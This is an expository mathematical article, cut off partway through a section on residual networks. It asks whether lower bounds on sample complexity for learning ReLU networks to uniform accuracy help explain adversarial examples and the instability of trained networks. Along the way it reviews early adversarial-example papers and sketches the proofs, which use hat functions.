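# Can sample complexity bounds explain why trained neural networks are unstable?

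## Instability, sample complexity and the claim that joins them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training fits the weights to a set of examples (pairs of an input and the right output), in the hope that the network will also give right outputs for other inputs. Trained networks often do so on average but still fail badly at particular inputs. Such failures are called *instability*, which means either that a small change in the input causes a large change or error in the output, or that an error is confined to small regions of the input space. The mathematical theory of *sample complexity* deals with how many examples a learning method needs to guarantee its accuracy. In 2022 three mathematicians connected the two subjects. They proved that one strict kind of accuracy can require more examples than people could ever collect, and suggested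 that results like theirs may help explain why trained networks are unstable.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, illustrate the problem by training a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The network's error averaged 0.0028 over the inputs but reached 0.19 at the worst input, about 68 times as large. Errors that large must be rare, because an average of 0.0028 allows at most about 1.5% of the inputs to have an error of 0.19. Berner and colleagues' slides enlarge two stretches of the input axis to show the model, target and samples. Each stretch is roughly a hundredth of a unit wide and easy to overlook on the full plot.

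The "ReLU" in the title refers to the most common simple network design. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and replaces negative results with zero. The resulting function is piecewise linear, which means it is made of flat pieces that meet at creases.

The experiment does not establish what caused the error, though. A different way of fitting a curve to the same 1,000 points might have done much better at the bad inputs, in which case the cause would be the training and not the number of samples.

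### The first reports of adversarial examples

The best-known instabilities were found in image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong, while people still judge it as before. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon.

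Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r such that the network assigns the wrong label to x + r, with every pixel value still in the legal range from 0 to 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they minimized a sum of two terms, one for the size of r and one for the network's error measured against the wrong label, and adjusted the balance between the terms until the network gave the wrong label. The search succeeded for every network they studied and every sample they tried. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, it produced pictures that look like the originals, and the network labels all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such images was about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1.

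Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and still measured 51% accuracy. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. The direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size.

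They also asked whether the failures depend on the particular training examples. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained networks of the same design on each half, and tested adversarial examples built against one network on the other. With the smallest changes that fooled the first network, only 5.9% of the examples fooled the second. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that strength. Using different training images should move any errors that come from accidental gaps between training points. Some errors did move, but many of the enlarged examples still fooled the second network.

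Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference the following year, replaced the search with a single step. Let J be the cost that training tries to reduce, and take its gradient with respect to the input x, that is, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the cost fastest. Then change every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

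$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. With ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, this step changed how GoogLeNet, a large image network, classified a photograph. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The two papers proposed different causes. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable "pockets", scattered so densely that one lies near almost every test image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that networks are too linear. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs. If the average size of a weight is m, and each input moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn. With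 ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, the sum shifts by 0.07 for a hundred inputs and by 70 for a hundred thousand. Many changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large one without any pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues also traced one network's outputs along the gradient-sign direction and found errors in long unbroken stretches.

Later work also cast doubt on the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Neither of the first two explanations settled why networks are unstable, which left room for one that starts from the data.

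### Errors and samples, defined

Any such explanation must specify what the network was supposed to learn. The *target function* is the true input-output rule that the learner is trying to recover, such as the wavy curve in the experiment above or the rule that assigns to each picture of a digit the digit a person would read there. The *target class* is the set of functions that we assume contains the target. For example, if a physicist knows that two quantities are proportional up to a constant offset, the target class is the set of straight lines. Berner and colleagues study classes that contain, or consist of, ReLU networks of a prescribed design.

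*Average error* is error averaged over inputs, such as the ordinary error rate on a test set. *Uniform error* is the largest error at any input. (Strictly, it ignores sets of inputs with zero volume; mathematicians write it as the L-infinity norm.) Suppose the target is zero everywhere on the interval from 0 to 1, and the network is too, except for one triangular spike of height 1 on a base 0.002 wide. The average error is the area of the triangle, 0.001, while the uniform error is 1. Functions that are zero except for one narrow peak are called *hat functions*.

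The *Lipschitz constant* measures how steep a function can get, as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It is 3 for the function 3x and 1,000 for the spike, which climbs one unit over a distance of 0.001. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on this constant for each of eight layers of AlexNet. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. A product this large allows for instability but doesn't prove it, since the true constant of the whole network may be far smaller.

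A *perturbation set* contains the altered versions of an input that an adversary may choose from, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.25. *Robust error* is the probability that a random input's perturbation set contains a version the network misclassifies. The 89.4% that Goodfellow and colleagues measured is a lower bound on the robust error of their maxout network on that test set, because their method tests only one altered version of each image and a better attack could find failures that it misses.

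Much of the later argument depends on the difference between uniform error and robust error, which are easy to confuse. Uniform error is the worst-case error over the entire input space, including inputs that resemble nothing in the world. Robust error is found by taking the worst-case error within a small neighbourhood of each natural input, then averaging over the natural inputs.

*Sample complexity* is the smallest number of samples with which some algorithm can guarantee a stated accuracy on every problem in a stated class. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, set the idea out formally. A method A that uses N samples picks N input points, receives the exact value of the target f at each, and turns the N values into a guess A(f). Its error over a class U is the error on the member of U where it does worst:

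$$e(A, U) = \sup_{f \in U} \| f - A(f) \|$$

The bars stand for the chosen measure of error, average or uniform. The optimal error for N samples is the lowest value of e that any method reaches, and the sample complexity for accuracy ε is the smallest N that brings the optimal error down to ε. For straight lines and zero error, the sample complexity is two, since two exact points fix a line. Grohs and colleagues extend the definition to methods that make random choices, which they measure by expected error.

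In this setting, the samples contain no noise, and the method can sample at any point and has unlimited computing time. If a method needs too many samples even under these favorable conditions, one with noisy data and limited computing time cannot guarantee better results.

### What a bound on samples establishes

An *upper bound* on sample complexity is a number of samples with which some method is guaranteed to succeed, and a *lower bound* is a number below which no method can guarantee success. For example, 500 samples is an upper bound for approximating functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose Lipschitz constant is at most 10, with a uniform error of at most 0.01. If we divide the interval into 500 equal parts and sample the middle of each, every input is within 0.001 of a sample, so copying the value of the nearest sample is wrong by at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01.

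With 499 samples, however they are placed, some input must lie more than 0.001 from all of them. At that input, one function can rise slightly above 0.01 and another can dip equally far below zero, while both are zero at every sample. Because the two functions give identical data, the method must return the same guess for both, so it errs by more than 0.01 on at least one of them. The lower bound is therefore also 500. With ten input variables instead of one, and distances measured by the largest change in any variable, the same argument gives 500 to the tenth power, nearly 10²⁷.

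Berner and colleagues proved both kinds of bound for ReLU networks. The number of samples needed for uniform accuracy grows exponentially with the input dimension and with the depth (the number of layers).

Such a bound is a *worst-case* statement. The formula above takes the maximum over the whole class, so a huge sample complexity means that any method with fewer samples misses the stated accuracy on at least one function in the class. A *typical-case* statement would concern the functions one is likely to meet, and the two can differ enormously. For example, the class with Lipschitz constant 10 contains the zero function, which the nearest-sample method gets exactly right with one sample, but the method needs 500 samples to guarantee the stated accuracy on every function in the class.

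The distinction between worst-case and typical-case requirements also applies to perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares a classifier that must withstand every perturbation with one that may fail on a small share ρ of them. For any threshold ρ₀ up to 0.3, there is a class of classifiers for which withstanding every perturbation requires on the order of log(1/ρ₀) samples, while tolerating failure on a share ρ₀ requires only a constant number, the same as ordinary learning. This example shows only that such classes exist, but it suggests that much of a sample requirement may come from demanding robustness to every perturbation.

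The other distinction is between a shortage of information and a shortage of computation. In the 499-sample argument, we cannot tell from the data which of the two functions is the true one, and more computing time would not help. In other problems, the data determine the answer closely enough, but it is hard to find. Grohs and colleagues recall that any member of the class that agrees with all the samples has an error at most twice the best achievable. However, the class may be so large and awkward that searching it for a good candidate is impractical.

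The theorem on ReLU networks concerns the information available to the learner. It also sets aside a third possible obstacle, the limits on what networks can express, because the target may itself be a ReLU network. Some network in the class then matches the target exactly, but the learner cannot tell which one.

By contrast, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* that the vulnerability of classifiers to adversarial examples in high dimension is probably not due to limits on information. They prove that, for a broad set of classification tasks, if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm that may take exponential time can find it from relatively few training examples. They then construct two tasks in which learning a robust classifier is computationally intractable.

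This theorem is compatible with the 2022 one, although they seem to contradict each other, because Bubeck and colleagues ask for robust classification while Berner and colleagues ask for a small error at every input. Which theorem is relevant to real networks depends on whether an adversarial example is the kind of failure that uniform error measures.

### The wording of the claim, and the argument behind it

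The mathematician Berner and two colleagues make a modest claim about instability. They anticipate that their results will "help explain well-known instability phenomena such as adversarial examples", and they note in the same closing section that their bounds concern the worst case. "Help explain" allows for several other causes, and for sample complexity contributing only a little. Their paper, presented as a poster at ICLR 2023, is chiefly about learning theory, and its theorems hold whether or not they help explain instability.

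Berner and Grohs, two of the three, make stronger claims in *Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms*, a short account of their research programme. They write that large errors in some regions of the input space are "at the heart of" several instabilities, including adversarial examples and the hallucinations that networks produce in image reconstruction. They also say they have developed techniques to prove these phenomena "inherent to all deep-learning-based methods". Their example is a network with fewer than 15,000 parameters. Any algorithm that provably trains it to a uniform accuracy of 0.001 would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe, whereas for polynomials about 15,000 samples would achieve zero error.

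The contrast with polynomials is striking, but the theorem does not justify the word "inherent". It rules out a guarantee over the whole class, which does not imply that every trained network fails, or that any particular one does. Berner and Grohs also describe their bounds as the number of samples needed to "completely prevent adversarial examples (on the whole domain)", and the qualification in parentheses is important. A network with a tiny error at every input would have essentially no adversarial examples, but a network could also be wildly wrong on meaningless inputs and still resist every small change to a real photograph.

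To account for the instability of the networks that people actually train, then, the argument has to be stronger than the paper's cautious sentence. It has four premises, of which the fourth is also the conclusion:

1. Uniform accuracy over a class of networks needs infeasibly many samples.
2. Adversarial examples are failures of uniform accuracy, of the kind the proof describes.
3. Real tasks are as hard as the worst members of the class.
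4. Too few samples is therefore what makes trained networks unstable.

The first premise is mathematical, and the only open question is which networks, error measures and sample sizes it covers. The second would fail if adversarial examples had a different shape from the errors in the proof, or if reducing robust error took far fewer samples than reducing uniform error. The third is an empirical claim about real-world tasks. Photographs of animals may follow a rule that is far easier to learn than the hardest function a deep network can compute, in which case the exponential bound, though correct, would have little relevance to photographs.

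The fourth premise is a claim about causes, and it can be wrong even where samples are scarce. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25. A linear function of 784 pixels has 785 parameters, so 785 well-placed exact values would determine it, and MNIST has thousands of 3s and 7s. A shortage of samples in the theorem's sense therefore cannot explain the classifier's errors on altered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues say that a linear model is too crude to be robust. Deep networks can represent robust functions, so they may fail for a different reason, and the evidence for the fourth premise has to come from them.

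The obvious test is to train a deep network on more data with the same method and see whether it fails less. A large improvement would support the premise, but little or no improvement would not refute it, because if the necessary number of samples is astronomical, even a tenfold increase might change almost nothing.

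## Why learning ReLU networks to uniform accuracy takes exponentially many samples

The first premise, that uniform accuracy needs infeasibly many samples, rests on Theorem 1.1 of *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. Its target class U contains every function that a ReLU network of a certain size can compute on the unit cube, the set of all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. The networks have d inputs, one output, L layers (at least three) and at most 3d neurons, or computing units, in each layer before the output. A number c limits their weights and added constants. Suppose that some algorithm recovers every function in U with a uniform error of at most ε from m samples. Then

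$$m \ge \left(\frac{\Omega}{32\,d\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}, \qquad \Omega = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c^{L}\, d^{\,1-2/q}}{8\cdot 3^{2/q}} & \text{if } q \le 2,\\[2ex] \dfrac{c^{L}\,(3d)^{(L-1)(1-2/q)}}{48} & \text{if } q > 2.\end{cases}$$

The number q determines how the limit c applies to each layer. If the size of every weight in the layer is raised to the power q, the q-th root of the sum may not exceed c. The same limit applies separately to the layer's added constants. With q = 2, this is the root of the sum of squares, so c limits all the layer's weights jointly. With q = ∞, it is the size of the largest weight, so each weight can be as large as c regardless of the others. Ω roughly measures how steep the functions in the class can get.

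The rest of the bound is raised to the power of the dimension d, and the depth L is an exponent within Ω. For ten inputs, q = ∞ and weights up to 1, each additional layer multiplies Ω by 30, and so multiplies the required number of samples by 30¹⁰, about 6 × 10¹⁴.

"Algorithm" has a broad meaning here. As in the general definition, the learner gets exact values and has unlimited computing time. It also knows the class U fully, including the network architecture and the limit on the weights. It may choose each input point after seeing the values at earlier ones, make random choices, and output any function, whether or not a network could compute it. Ordinary training is a special case, since it usually takes its points from a fixed data set and always outputs a network.

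Letting the learner choose each point after seeing the values at earlier ones can help a lot. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of how many measurements it takes to recover a function, gives a simple example. Suppose a function rises continuously from −1 to 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and we want to find where it crosses zero. With 20 points fixed in advance, we can guarantee the answer only to within 1/42. If we instead check the sign at the midpoint, keep the half that must contain the crossing, and repeat, 20 points locate it to within one two-millionth. For ReLU networks and uniform error, no adaptive strategy gives a comparable gain, and the proof shows why.

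### A peak between the samples

The proof needs hat functions that small networks can compute. Pick any point y in the cube. Since ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) equals |t|, two neurons per input are enough for the first layer to measure how far each coordinate of x is from the matching coordinate of y. One neuron in the second layer then computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - M\,(|x_1-y_1| + \dots + |x_d-y_d|)\big)$$

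This function is 1 at y, decreases linearly with the sum of the coordinate distances from y, and is zero once that sum reaches 1/M. The later layers pass it on and can magnify it. Reversing the signs of the last weights turns the peak into an equally deep dip. Because y can be any point and M can be large, the peak can be anywhere and as narrow as we like. The limit on the weights restricts only the steepness, so a peak half as wide can be only half as high.

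Suppose a learner has taken m samples. If we cut the cube into more than m equal cells, at least one cell has no sample in its interior, and we put a hat of some height a inside it. The hat is zero at every sample, and so is a pit of depth a in the same place. The data are therefore the same for the hat, the pit and the function that is zero everywhere, so the learner gives the same answer for all three. At the centre of the hat, that answer differs from the hat or the pit by at least a.

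Choosing the points adaptively doesn't help, because the learner can still receive only zeros. We can run it on the zero function, record the m points it queries, and then place the hat in a cell that contains none of them. When we run it on the hat, the first value is again zero, so it queries the same second point, gets zero again, and so on through all m points. In the zero-crossing problem, each answer ruled out half of the remaining interval, but here a zero rules out only the hats that cover that one point.

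Krieg and Ullrich use the standard name *fooling function* for a function like h. They date the founding work on such problems to Bakhvalov's 1959 study of numerical integration, the computing of averages and areas from samples. *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* (2014) describes the argument behind his lower bound. He constructs 2n bumps that do not overlap and gives each a plus or a minus sign, so n samples leave at least half of the signs undetermined. Berner and colleagues add a proof that ReLU networks of modest size can represent the necessary bumps, with explicit heights.

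### A million samples in ten dimensions

With ten inputs, cutting each side of the cube into four parts gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells with sides of 1/4, so a million samples leave at least 48,576 of them empty. Suppose the target may have Lipschitz constant S, where the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any coordinate (the *maximum norm*). The centre of an empty cell is then 1/8 from its boundary, so a pyramid that is zero on the boundary and rises with slope S reaches a height of S/8 at the centre. The learner's uniform error on either the pyramid or its mirror image is therefore at least S/8.

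The same error is tiny on average. In ten dimensions, a pyramid's volume is its height times its base divided by 11, so a learner that answers "zero everywhere" has an average error of (S/8) / (11 × 1,048,576), or about 1/11,500,000 of its worst error. With S = 8, the learner is wrong by 1 at the peak and by 0.00000009 on average. Its error exceeds half the peak only in an inner cube half as wide as the cell, which contains one input in 2³⁰, about a billion. A test set of a million random inputs would almost certainly contain no inputs from that cube.

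(The hat in the paper's proof is somewhat lower. It adds up the distances in all the coordinates, so moving every coordinate at once changes its value ten times as fast as moving one. With the same S it therefore reaches S/80 in this example. In exchange, two layers of neurons before the output are enough to build it.)

### Why random choices do not help

A randomized learner samples different points each time it runs, so we can no longer run it once and then place the hat where it didn't sample. Instead, we average over many possible hats.

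Suppose the learner uses m samples on average. We cut the cube into at least 4m cells and consider a hat of height a and a pit of depth a in each. With probability at least one half, the learner uses no more than 2m samples, because otherwise its average would exceed m. If we fix the coin tosses in one of these cases, the learner becomes deterministic, and on the zero function it visits at most half of the cells. In every cell it misses, it gives the same answer for the hat and the pit, so its errors on the two average at least a. Its average error over all the hats and pits is therefore at least a/2. When we include the coin tosses that lead to more than 2m samples, the average is still at least a/4, so the learner's expected error on at least one of these targets is at least a/4.

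Randomness therefore helps the learner by only a constant factor. It helps much more with some other problems. Krieg and Ullrich point out that the average value of a function is easy to estimate from random samples in any dimension, with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√n for n samples, even for classes on which every deterministic method needs exponentially many samples. Randomness helps less here because a random point is no more likely than a fixed one to hit a narrow hat that could be anywhere.

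The fuller version of the result, Theorem 2.2, applies to any target class that contains these networks, to any width B, and to average as well as uniform error. Its hats may vary in only s of the d inputs, where s is at most B/3, and the uniform error it guarantees after m samples is

$$\frac{\Omega}{32\,s}\; m^{-1/s}$$

with s and B taking the place of d and 3d in Ω. The width therefore matters twice. It increases the steepness when q is above 2, and it determines how many inputs the hats can depend on. With 100 inputs but only nine neurons per layer, s is at most 3, and the bound grows only with the cube of 1/ε. For the bound to be exponential in the dimension, the width has to grow along with it.

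### Fifteen inputs and seven layers

Berner and colleagues illustrate their theorem with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights up to 2. Here q = ∞ and the width is 45, so that

$$\Omega = \frac{2^{7}\cdot 45^{6}}{48} \approx 2.2\times 10^{10}$$

Dividing by 32 × 15 leaves about 4.6 × 10⁷. For an accuracy of ε = 1/1024, we multiply by 1,024 to get 4.7 × 10¹⁰, then raise that to the fifteenth power to get about 10¹⁶⁰ samples.

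Nearly all of this comes from magnification. If all 45 neurons in one layer hold the same value, a neuron in the next layer that adds them up with weight 2 each gets 90 times that value. After two layers have built the hat, five more can magnify it by 90⁵, or about 6 billion. Ordinary weights are enough for this, provided they all have the same sign.

The hats behind the number 10¹⁶⁰ are roughly 0.004 high, about four times the accuracy demanded, and with a slope of some 6 billion they are only about a trillionth of a unit wide. Real inputs rarely have such fine resolution. If each of the 15 input coordinates could take only 256 values, as a pixel can in an ordinary image, there would be 256¹⁵, or about 10³⁶, possible inputs, and a learner could query the target at each one. That is still far too many queries to make in practice, but it is smaller than 10¹⁶⁰ by a factor of 10¹²⁴.

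One might also object that the accuracy of 1/1024 is absolute, while some functions in this class reach values of about 1.7 × 10¹³ (when every weight, constant and input is at its maximum). Krieg and Ullrich recommend comparing the error with the *initial error*, the smallest error anyone can guarantee without samples, so that a problem doesn't seem hard just because it is badly scaled. For this class the initial error is also about 1.7 × 10¹³, and if we require only an error 1,024 times smaller than that, the theorem's bound falls below one sample.

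We can answer this objection by removing from the class every network whose output ever leaves the range from −1 to 1. The hats in the proof are only 0.004 high, so they stay in the class and the bound of 10¹⁶⁰ still holds. The class is hard to learn because its functions are steep, and their large values are a side effect.

### An upper bound from steepness alone

Theorem 2.4 gives a sufficient number of samples, using the nearest-sample method from the previous section on a regular grid. To find the method's error, we need to know how steep the networks can be.

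Follow two inputs through the network and watch the distance between them, measured in the ordinary straight-line way. The ReLU step never increases it. With q = ∞, a layer that turns a numbers into b numbers multiplies it by at most c√(ab). Multiplying these factors over all the layers, for networks of width B, gives an upper bound Λ on the Lipschitz constant:

$$\Lambda = c^{L}\,\sqrt{d}\;B^{\,L-1}$$

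For q up to 2 the bound is just c^L, and between 2 and infinity the factor √d B^(L−1) enters with the exponent 1 − 2/q. On a grid with k points along each side, no input is farther than √d/(2k) from a grid point, so copying the nearest value is wrong by at most Λ√d/(2k). If we choose k just large enough for this to be ε, the total number of grid points is at most

$$m \le \left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\Lambda}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

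For the network with 15 inputs, the upper bound is about 10²⁴³, so the true sample complexity lies between 10¹⁶⁰ and 10²⁴³. The range is enormous, but even the lower end is far more samples than anyone could collect. Berner and colleagues concede that their bounds leave a gap. For q = ∞ and a width of 3d, the expressions inside the two d-th powers differ by a factor of 1,536d². In this example the factor is 345,600, which produces the gap when raised to the fifteenth power. The bounds differ only in how they depend on the dimension, since the accuracy, weight limit, width and depth enter both in the same way.

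### Any steep function is this hard to learn

The grid method needs only the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how steep the target can be, and doesn't use the fact that the target is a network. Even so, no method can beat it on the whole class by more than a factor that depends on the dimension. In the worst case, a learner who knows the Lipschitz constant therefore gains hardly anything from also knowing the exact network design, with its 11,116 adjustable parameters.

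The same exponential growth was known for Lipschitz functions long before anyone proved it for networks. *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration* suggests that Maung Zho Newn and Sharygin may have published the first proof in 1971. Krieg and Ullrich give a short modern proof that at least (1/(8ε))^d samples are needed to learn every function on the d-dimensional cube whose Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is at most 1, with an error of at most ε, where ε is below 1/8. For a Lipschitz constant S, ε/S replaces ε. *Algorithms and Complexity for Functions on General Domains* (2019) proves a lower bound of the same form for very general regions of unit volume, not just the cube.

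So the 2022 theorem is largely about steep functions in high dimension, and networks are hard to learn because depth and width allow them to be steep. Networks are special in how quickly the steepness builds up. In a network of fixed width, it can multiply with every layer, so the sample bound is also exponential in the depth.

Krieg and Ullrich's survey covers classes of functions that lack the sharp creases of ReLU networks but also take exponentially many samples. One class consists of functions of d variables that have derivatives of every order, where the function and all its derivatives are at most 1 in absolute value. Guaranteeing a uniform error below 1 on that class takes at least 2^(d/2) samples when d is even, and random choices do not remove the exponential growth. More specific knowledge about the target can remove it. For example, if the target is known to be a product of d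 functions of one variable each, with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constants of at most 1, the number of samples needed for a given uniform accuracy grows only polynomially with d.

### The effect of limits on the weights

Stricter limits on the weights lower the bound by limiting how steep the network can be. In the example with 15 inputs, seven layers, c = 2 and ε = 1/1024, the lower bound drops from 10¹⁶⁰ to about 7 × 10¹⁵ samples if c limits the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer (q = 2) instead of each weight separately. The network can then no longer gain steepness by adding up 45 full-strength copies, and Ω no longer depends on the width. With c = 1, the bound drops below one sample, so the theorem no longer excludes anything. The grid method would still need about 10⁵⁴ samples in that case, and the two bounds don't determine how many are necessary.

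A limit on single weights has to be much tighter to have this effect. Even if no weight exceeds 0.15, which is about one divided by the square root of the width, a layer can magnify a value almost sevenfold by adding up 45 copies, and the lower bound is still about 10⁴².

These limits apply to the target function, so a learner cannot impose them. Training often includes a penalty for large weights, which makes the trained network less steep but does not change the target. If the target has narrow peaks, a network too flat to represent them will miss them no matter how many samples it gets. A penalty helps when the target is known not to be steep, but in that case the smaller bound already applies.

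### Why average accuracy stays feasible

Networks differ from general Lipschitz functions in average error. For the full Lipschitz class, average accuracy takes about as many samples as uniform accuracy, and Krieg and Ullrich's lower bound covers both. Their fooling function is the distance from x to the nearest sample, which is zero at every sample and rises in all the gaps between them. In ten dimensions, with a million samples and Lipschitz constant S, its average value is at least 0.03S, while the single pyramid in the example above averages about 0.00000001S.

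A small network can put a hat into one gap, but it doesn't have enough parameters to fill millions of arbitrary gaps while staying at zero on every sample. The lower bound in Theorem 2.2 changes accordingly. If we measure the error in the L^p norm, where p = 1 is the plain average, p = 2 the root of the average square and p = ∞ the uniform error, the bound shrinks with the number of samples like

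$$m^{-1/p\,-\,1/d}$$

For p = ∞ this is m^(−1/d), which barely decreases as m grows when d is large. For p = 2 it falls faster than 1/√m in every dimension, so the hat functions no longer rule out a 1/√m rate.

A lower bound that allows success does not guarantee it, but Berner and colleagues note that learning in the L² norm is feasible, and a standard counting argument explains why. We assume that the target's values lie between −1 and 1. Rounding every parameter of the network to a fine grid reduces the infinite class to a finite list of N candidates, at least one of which is within ε/4 of the target at every input. We also cut off the candidates' outputs at −1 and 1. We then draw random inputs and keep only the candidates that are within ε/4 of the target at all of them.

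Consider a bad candidate, one whose root-mean-square error is above ε. It is nowhere wrong by more than 2, so it must be wrong by more than ε/2 on a share of at least 3ε²/16 of the inputs, because otherwise its average square error would be too small. Each random sample therefore exposes it with at least that probability, and the chance that it survives m samples is at most exp(−3ε²m/16). To be rid of all the bad candidates at once, with high probability, we need slightly more than

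$$m = \frac{16}{3\,\varepsilon^{2}}\,\ln N$$

samples. For the network with 15 inputs the rounding has to be extremely fine, at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, since the layers magnify any change in a parameter. That leaves some 5 × 10¹⁷ possible values for each of the 11,116 parameters. But the formula contains only the logarithm of N, which is about 450,000. For ε = 1/1024 the result is roughly 2.5 × 10¹² samples, and for ε = 1/32 about 2 billion. Those are large numbers, and nobody could search the list of candidates in practice, but they are nothing like 10¹⁶⁰. Steepness enters this calculation through a logarithm, while for the uniform error it enters through a d-th power.

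A similar split appears with noisy samples and a more ordinary learner. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks fitted by least squares. It constructs a case in which the fitted networks have uniformly bounded Lipschitz constants and their L² error shrinks at the best rate that any method can guarantee. Their uniform error, however, shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)) for n samples in d dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving an error that shrinks at this rate takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data.

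## Other activation functions, architectures and error measures

The 2022 theorem covers ReLU networks of one prescribed size. Grohs and Voigtlaender, who proved it with a coauthor, had earlier published an asymptotic result in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021). They studied how fast a learner's error can shrink as the number of samples grows, for functions that networks approximate well. A function belongs to their target class, which depends on a number α, if for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of it at every input. With α = 4, doubling n divides this error bound by 16.

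One might hope for the same return on samples, since n unknown weights should take roughly n samples to determine. For networks this hope fails. If no weight exceeds 1 and the networks have at most L layers (L at least 3), the best possible uniform error after m samples shrinks like m^(−β), where

$$\beta = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$$

With ten inputs, α = 4 and four layers, β is 1/15, so halving the error takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as many samples. The difference between α and β is called the *theory-to-practice gap*, a term from Adcock and Dexter, who found in experiments that common training algorithms generally fall short of theoretical approximation rates.

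A rough calculation explains the formula. Copying a value into n neurons and adding up the copies multiplies the value by n, using two layers and about 2n weights. With L layers, n weights can therefore produce a slope of about n^⌊L/2⌋. But a hat function that takes n weights to build can be at most about n^(−α) high, because smaller networks must already approximate it to within that error, and they may do no better than the zero function. Its width is its height divided by its slope. Setting this width equal to the typical distance between m samples, m^(−1/d), gives a height of m^(−β). Deeper networks have a smaller β, so the height shrinks more slowly as samples are added, and with no limit on depth β is zero.

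Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that deep learning is unsuitable where high uniform accuracy is required, if all we know about the target is that networks approximate it well. They add that weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, does not close the gap. A rate leaves out constant factors, so it does not determine the size of the error after a million samples. The explicit bounds of 2022 do, but they can be uninformative for networks with small weights, as the example with c = 1 showed.

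### Average error and integrals

The gap is much less severe for average error. Grohs and colleagues prove that in the L^p norm the rate is at most

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor L/2 \rfloor}$$

and so never more than 1/p + 1/d. For the root-mean-square error (p = 2) in the example above, this gives 0.57, while the 2021 bound was 1.17. The improvement comes from placing a single hat at random where the earlier proof combined many. Grohs and Voigtlaender also show that some method achieves a rate of at least 1/(2 + 2/α), which is 0.4 here. Halving the root-mean-square error therefore takes between about 3.4 and 5.7 times as many samples, whereas halving the uniform error takes 32,768 times as many. Nobody knows whether the upper limit is the true rate.

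Even these rates are far below α = 4, so a gap remains. But the guaranteed rate of 0.4 does not depend on d. As d grows, the upper limit approaches 1/2, the ordinary rate at which averages of random samples converge. If we want only the average value of the target, randomized methods do better, with a rate of at least 0.9 in the same example. The first premise is therefore true only of uniform error, and an explanation of instability cannot use average error instead.

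### When the input is itself a function

In *operator learning*, a network takes a whole function as input. For example, it might take the temperature at every point along a metal rod and predict the temperature at the middle an hour later. A common design, the deep operator network (DeepONet), reduces the input function to a finite list of measurements and feeds them to an ordinary network.

A DeepONet may use any number of measurements, so its target class contains a version of the hard d-input class for every d. The rate is therefore at most 1/p + 1/d for every d, which means it is at most 1/p. Grohs and colleagues prove this for DeepONets and for a family of architectures that includes the Fourier neural operator, which is popular for physical simulations.

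For uniform error, 1/p is zero, so the guaranteed error cannot shrink at any algebraic rate m^(−β) with β positive. It may still shrink more slowly. If it shrank like 1/log m, for instance, halving it would require squaring the number of samples, from a million to a trillion.

These theorems assume that the inputs vary in infinitely many independent directions. Random sums of sine waves do if each wave has its own random strength. Temperature profiles produced by three adjustable burners may not, and a learner who knew about the burners would then face a problem with only three input variables.

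### Hats in residual and convolutional networks

A more restrictive architecture might rule out the hats. *The Sampling Complexity of Learning Invertible Residual Neural Networks* (Li, Grohs and Petersen, 2024) examines networks in which each block adds a correction G(x) to its input x, giving x + G(x). If the Lipschitz constant of G is below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, so different inputs always give different outputs and the block is invertible. Some generative models rely on this property.

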